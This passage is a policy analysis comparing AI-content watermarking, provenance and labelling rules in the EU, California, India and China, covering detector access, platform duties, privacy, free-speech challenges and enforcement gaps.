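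In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) summarises the final version. Providers generally have to use at least two kinds of mark, such as signed metadata and a watermark, because no single kind meets all the requirements of the AI Act. They must also forbid users to strip the metadata and offer a detector that is normally free, although small providers may charge for heavy use if detection is expensive.

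By 2 February 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors work together so that nobody has to try each company's tool in turn. They could send each query to the right detector, put a readable marker in the file that points to it, or share one detector. This may be the most useful part of the code for verifiers.

Access to text detectors is less settled. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers must make detection available to the people who may see the content. Anthropic's text detector is open mainly to the groups guaranteed free access by the code, such as regulators and journalists. If these limits last, they seem hard to reconcile with the guidelines.

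The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the code on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the providers. Many other signatories are small consultancies, recruiters and advertising agencies, so the total is a poor guide to how much AI content the code covers. xAI, Midjourney and TikTok are not on the list. Neither are Luma and Kling AI, whose files rarely got labels in the September audit.

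Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey Article 50. They must show that their own measures are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code, and can expect more questions from regulators. Signing therefore mainly saves trouble for companies that already intended to comply.

Providers of systems that were on the EU market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, as Jarovsky explains. These systems included most of the popular generators. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their test in September, so a generator that added no machine-readable mark then may not have broken any EU rule. The same test today would be much better evidence of whether the law works. Even so, providers don't have to mark anything their systems made before 2 August.

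### California's three laws

California's legislature passed SB 942 in 2024. The law required providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible mark, and supply a free AI detection tool. In 2025, AB 853 postponed the start of SB 942 to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules, and added duties for platforms, sites that host AI models and camera makers.

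SB 1000 rewrote much of SB 942 on 30 September 2026, less than two months after SB 942 took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the main changes. The law now covers any generator available to the public in California, regardless of how many users it has. The hidden mark must still record the provider, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It must also record whether the system created the content or only altered it.

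A "disclosure verification tool" replaces the detection tool. The new name is more accurate because the tool checks for the provider's own marks and doesn't estimate whether an unmarked file is AI-made. A provider may send people to another company's tool and may limit access to prevent abuse.

SB 1000 also requires the hidden mark to follow, or work with, recognised industry standards. Without this requirement, a provider could have complied with SB 942 by using a mark that no platform had to read, because AB 853 only required platforms to look for marks that meet such standards.

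The rules for licensees, companies that use a provider's system under licence, are weaker than they appear because the provider has no duty to monitor them. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it breaks the law, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report what it did. If the licensee does neither, the provider must tell the state's Attorney General. A system without marks could run for years before the provider learns of it and the first deadline begins.

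The trade group TechNet objected that an earlier version of the rule made developers police their customers. Checking every customer would be expensive, but a provider could quickly test a sample of its licensees' public output for its own mark. The present rule gives providers a reason not to do this, because they have a duty to act only if they know of a problem.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) sets out what happens next. From 1 January 2027, social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users must:

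- look for standard provenance data in the content they distribute
- show users whether such data exists and which AI system or camera it names
- let users inspect the data
- not knowingly strip it, as far as that is technically feasible

A platform whose own software strips credentials during conversion would find it hard to claim it did not know, especially after the published audits. It might still argue that keeping the credentials is not feasible, but that argument looks weak for large companies, since a platform can sign a new manifest for each converted version.

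Camera makers' duties begin in 2028 and apply only to models first produced for sale from then on. These cameras and phones must record their make, model and the time of capture by default. Most people will keep using older devices for years, so unsigned photographs will remain ordinary.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A platform that ignored its duties for a year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted only days. If the court also counted each video, a platform that mishandled a thousand videos in one day would owe $5 million. The difference will matter to a company deciding how much to spend on compliance.

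### What is left after California dropped the visible mark

Providers in California no longer have to offer a visible mark, and these laws don't require anyone else to show viewers anything until January 2027, when large platforms must start informing them. Until then, someone who doubts a clip has to find and run the right company's tool. The platform duties also won't apply to clips sent by email or posted on small websites, where a visible mark would have stayed in the picture.

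*SB 1000* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version of the bill, gives both sides of the debate over visible labels. The bill's author, state senator Josh Becker, argued that these labels make unlabelled content look authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, replied that they are still the easiest way for consumers to see where content came from.

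Some experimental evidence supports Becker's worry, but the worry applies equally to the notices that platforms must show from January. The advocacy group is right about ease of use, but the old law only gave users an option. California has lost very little protection against fraudsters, who would have declined it. Honest users have lost a convenience, though they can still write a caption. The state has also made viewers depend more on platforms that, until recently, missed many of the marks they received.

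### India: declarations and a three-hour deadline

India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026 and gave companies ten days to comply. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) explains that the rules cover synthetic audio, pictures and video that seem real. Services offering tools to make such content must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier, and they must not let anyone remove either. They must also use technical measures to stop people from making illegal content.

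Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, take reasonable technical measures to check the answer, and label anything synthetic they find. The main difference from California is that a platform there only has to look for marks. If the fraudster strips the marks from the director's clip and declares it genuine, a large platform in India still has to check that claim.

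Platforms must carry out removal orders from a court or the government within three hours, down from 36. The amendments also shortened the deadlines for handling users' complaints, to two hours for those about intimate images. Fast removal can keep many people from seeing the content, but it also leaves a platform almost no time to question a mistaken or politically motivated order.

Indian law protects platforms from liability for users' content only if they exercise due diligence. A large platform fails in that duty if it knowingly permits, or fails to act against, synthetic content that breaks the rules, and it could then face legal claims over the content itself. Because this potential liability has no fixed limit, a cautious platform may label or remove far too much. Suppose it values a correct label at 19, mostly for the legal risk avoided, and puts the harm of a wrong one at 1. Under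 the earlier formula, it should label any video that is more than 5% likely to be synthetic.

### China: three grades of label

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, assign duties to more of the parties involved than any of the other laws. Providers must add visible or audible labels to content that could confuse the public, as well as a hidden record in the file's metadata. Users who post AI content must declare it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

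Platforms must check the metadata of what users upload, and the wording of the label depends on what they find:

- if the metadata records that the content is AI-generated, the label states this
- if the metadata contains no such record but the user declares the content, the label states that it may be AI-generated
- if neither applies but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it can label the content as suspected of being AI-generated

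The platform also writes the result, its own name or code and a reference number into the file, where the next platform can read them. No other law in the comparison requires platforms to pass information on like this. The graded wording also makes sense, because wrongly labelling a photograph "suspected" does less harm to the photographer than wrongly stating as fact that it is AI-generated. The middle grade, "may be", is odd because it casts doubt on a user's admission of using AI, which is usually true.

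A provider can supply content without the visible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep records for at least six months. This exemption helps film-makers and advertisers, but it also gives a dishonest user a file with only the hidden record, which is easier to lose than the visible label.

The measures set no fines and leave penalties to other laws. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. This is evidence of enforcement against users, but finding out what share of AI content carries a label would require testing the platforms, as Indicator and Rijsbosch and colleagues did elsewhere.

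### Whether the laws demand more than the technology can do

Even the laws' supporters have given evidence that marking is immature. Becker conceded that some methods aren't yet robust against attack or ordinary conversion. Garina notes that the EU's code came before any common benchmarks, so providers will at first judge their marks by their own tests. California's law calls for hidden marks that are permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but anyone can delete a content credential.

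Lawmakers reply that they require only what is feasible. California requires marking only as far as it is technically feasible. In the EU, a provider doesn't have to use a method that nobody has developed yet, but it can't argue that a workable method is too hard for a company of its size. Costs still affect how much the law demands.

The reply is convincing about marking content and reading standard marks, since companies already do both. Some of the criticism is also out of date. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that common screenshot tools can strip watermarks fairly easily, but the watermark Nemecek and colleagues tested survived every simulated screenshot.

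The case for making platforms check content is much weaker when the content has no provenance marks. The EU's code makes forensic detection optional because the tools aren't good enough, but India expects large platforms to check users' declarations. Suppose users declare a million images genuine and 5% are really synthetic. The best detector in *LAION-Mobile*, at its looser threshold, would catch 6,750 of the 50,000 fakes and wrongly flag 47,500 genuine images. A commercial detector may do far better, but the platform would still need a cautious label or many human reviewers.

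Separate mandates can also produce incompatible marks. China's national standard prescribes its own metadata field, which is probably the unfamiliar tag that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in files from Kling AI, a Chinese generator. If so, Kling had marked its files as Chinese law requires, and the Western platforms weren't reading that format.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

WITNESS, which helps people film human rights abuses, has long argued that provenance records should show how a piece of media was made, not who made it. People who film police violence or satirize powerful politicians may be in danger if the files can be traced to them.

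The EU has largely accepted this argument. Under its guidelines, marks concern how content was made, and providers should not process information about the content's creator for marking. California generally bars verification tools from revealing personal information without the person's express consent, and restricts what providers may collect through these tools.

California's hidden mark contains a unique identifier and the exact time of creation. If a provider keeps ordinary account records that connect the identifier to a user, a court order could still reveal who made the picture. The camera rules create a similar risk, because the phone's model and the time of filming may be enough to identify the person who filmed. Users should be able to switch the record off, but viewers may then distrust the footage.

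The objection that even an accurate mark can endanger the person who made the content is strongest in India and China. Services in India must warn users that if they misuse synthetic content, their identity may be disclosed to victims. Disclosure could help a woman find out who made a deepfake of her. In China, where online accounts are generally tied to real identities, a reference number in the file could help the authorities trace a critic.

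### Compelled speech

A law that makes people say something can violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court gave governments more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising, as long as the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. An AI company could argue that this standard does not cover a required provenance mark, because its images are not advertising and the mark makes people distrust them.

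California has already lost cases over related laws, including AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election content and required labels on satire. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of AB 2839, objecting that the required label would have filled the screen of a satirical video. A hidden mark is much easier to defend because it leaves the picture as the speaker intended and records only a technical fact. Dropping the visible mark from the provenance law therefore probably made that law safer in court, even though the mark was optional.

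The platform duties are more open to legal challenge. The court later held that platforms' federal immunity for content that others provide overrode AB 2655, which required them to remove or label election deepfakes. AB 853 is less intrusive, since platforms only have to pass on information already in the file. If a similar challenge to it succeeded, California would still have marks in the files, but no one would be required to show them.

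The EU lets deepfakes in art and satire carry a less intrusive label that doesn't spoil the work, but a deepfake that is partly satire and partly news must carry the normal label. That is reasonable for a fake bulletin that viewers could take seriously, though satirists who imitate news programmes will have to be careful.

### Models that anyone can download

Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but not a model published on its own. The European Commission only encourages developers of these models to build marking into them. A company that turns the model into an app becomes a provider and has to mark the output. Someone who runs the model for personal use has no duty to mark or label anything.

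California tries to close this gap through the websites that host models. From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the required marks. Because SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, this could affect hobbyists' projects as well as large releases. Some developers will probably add a marking step, and many casual users will leave it switched on.

A determined user can download the software and delete the marking step, or get an unmarked model from a site outside California's reach. Copies that people have already downloaded will also keep working. The rule could still be worth having for ordinary users, as long as small developers can meet it by adding free, standard software.

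### Too many labels

The EU and California both exclude small edits so that labels do not appear on everything made with any use of AI. California's exclusions include cropping, resizing and colour changes. The European Commission exempts spelling corrections and noise reduction, but requires marks on summaries and on edits that change what a picture means.

According to Covington, the May draft required marks on AI translations and on black-and-white pictures that AI had coloured. The July version exempts both. The exemption for translations seems right, because the ideas remain the writer's. But providers may mark more than the law requires, and Claude's watermark also appears in translations.

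People who speak through AI voice tools because of a disability have a stronger complaint. Disability Rights California warned that marking their speech would misrepresent it as synthetic and could reveal their disability. Becker at first rejected an exemption because dishonest companies might abuse it. The final law exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029 and sets a $50,000 penalty for falsely claiming the exemption. After that, the hidden mark must identify the system as assistive, which could still reveal the speaker's disability. The EU's approach is better because it treats such speech as the person's own words and requires no mark.

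### Steps without a responsible party

Suppose the fraudster posts the director's clip in February 2027, after California's platform duties have begun. In the EU, the generator's maker must mark the clip, and the law then relies on the fraudster to label it. Unless the DSA requires a very large network to act, nobody has to preserve the mark or show it to viewers. The EU could fix much of this by making platforms display valid, standard marks, as California will. This would demand far less of platforms than searching for every fake.

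In California, a large network must show a file's provenance mark if the mark is still there. Nobody has to look for unmarked AI content, and people who publish deepfakes have no general duty under these laws to label them. The platform rules also don't cover small networks or ordinary email, so an employee who receives a deepfake as an email attachment gets no notice.

India requires large platforms, but not smaller ones, to check for false declarations. Its ban on removing marks applies to services that offer AI tools, so it may not cover a platform that loses another company's mark when converting a file. A fraudster who runs a model on a home computer doesn't use such a service. China's rules cover most of these steps, but if a clip arrives without metadata or a declaration, the label depends on the platform finding other traces of AI.

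None of the four ensures that the employee notices the label or telephones the director. On the rough figures used earlier, even if California's rules made platforms label every marked file they received, labels would protect only about 1.8% of viewers who would otherwise be misled, up from about 1.1%. The requirements that labels be clear and conspicuous may therefore matter more than how many files platforms label, and regulators should test them with real viewers.

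The laws also don't appear to require platforms to publish the share of marked files they label correctly, so regulators would have to run regular upload tests to measure it.
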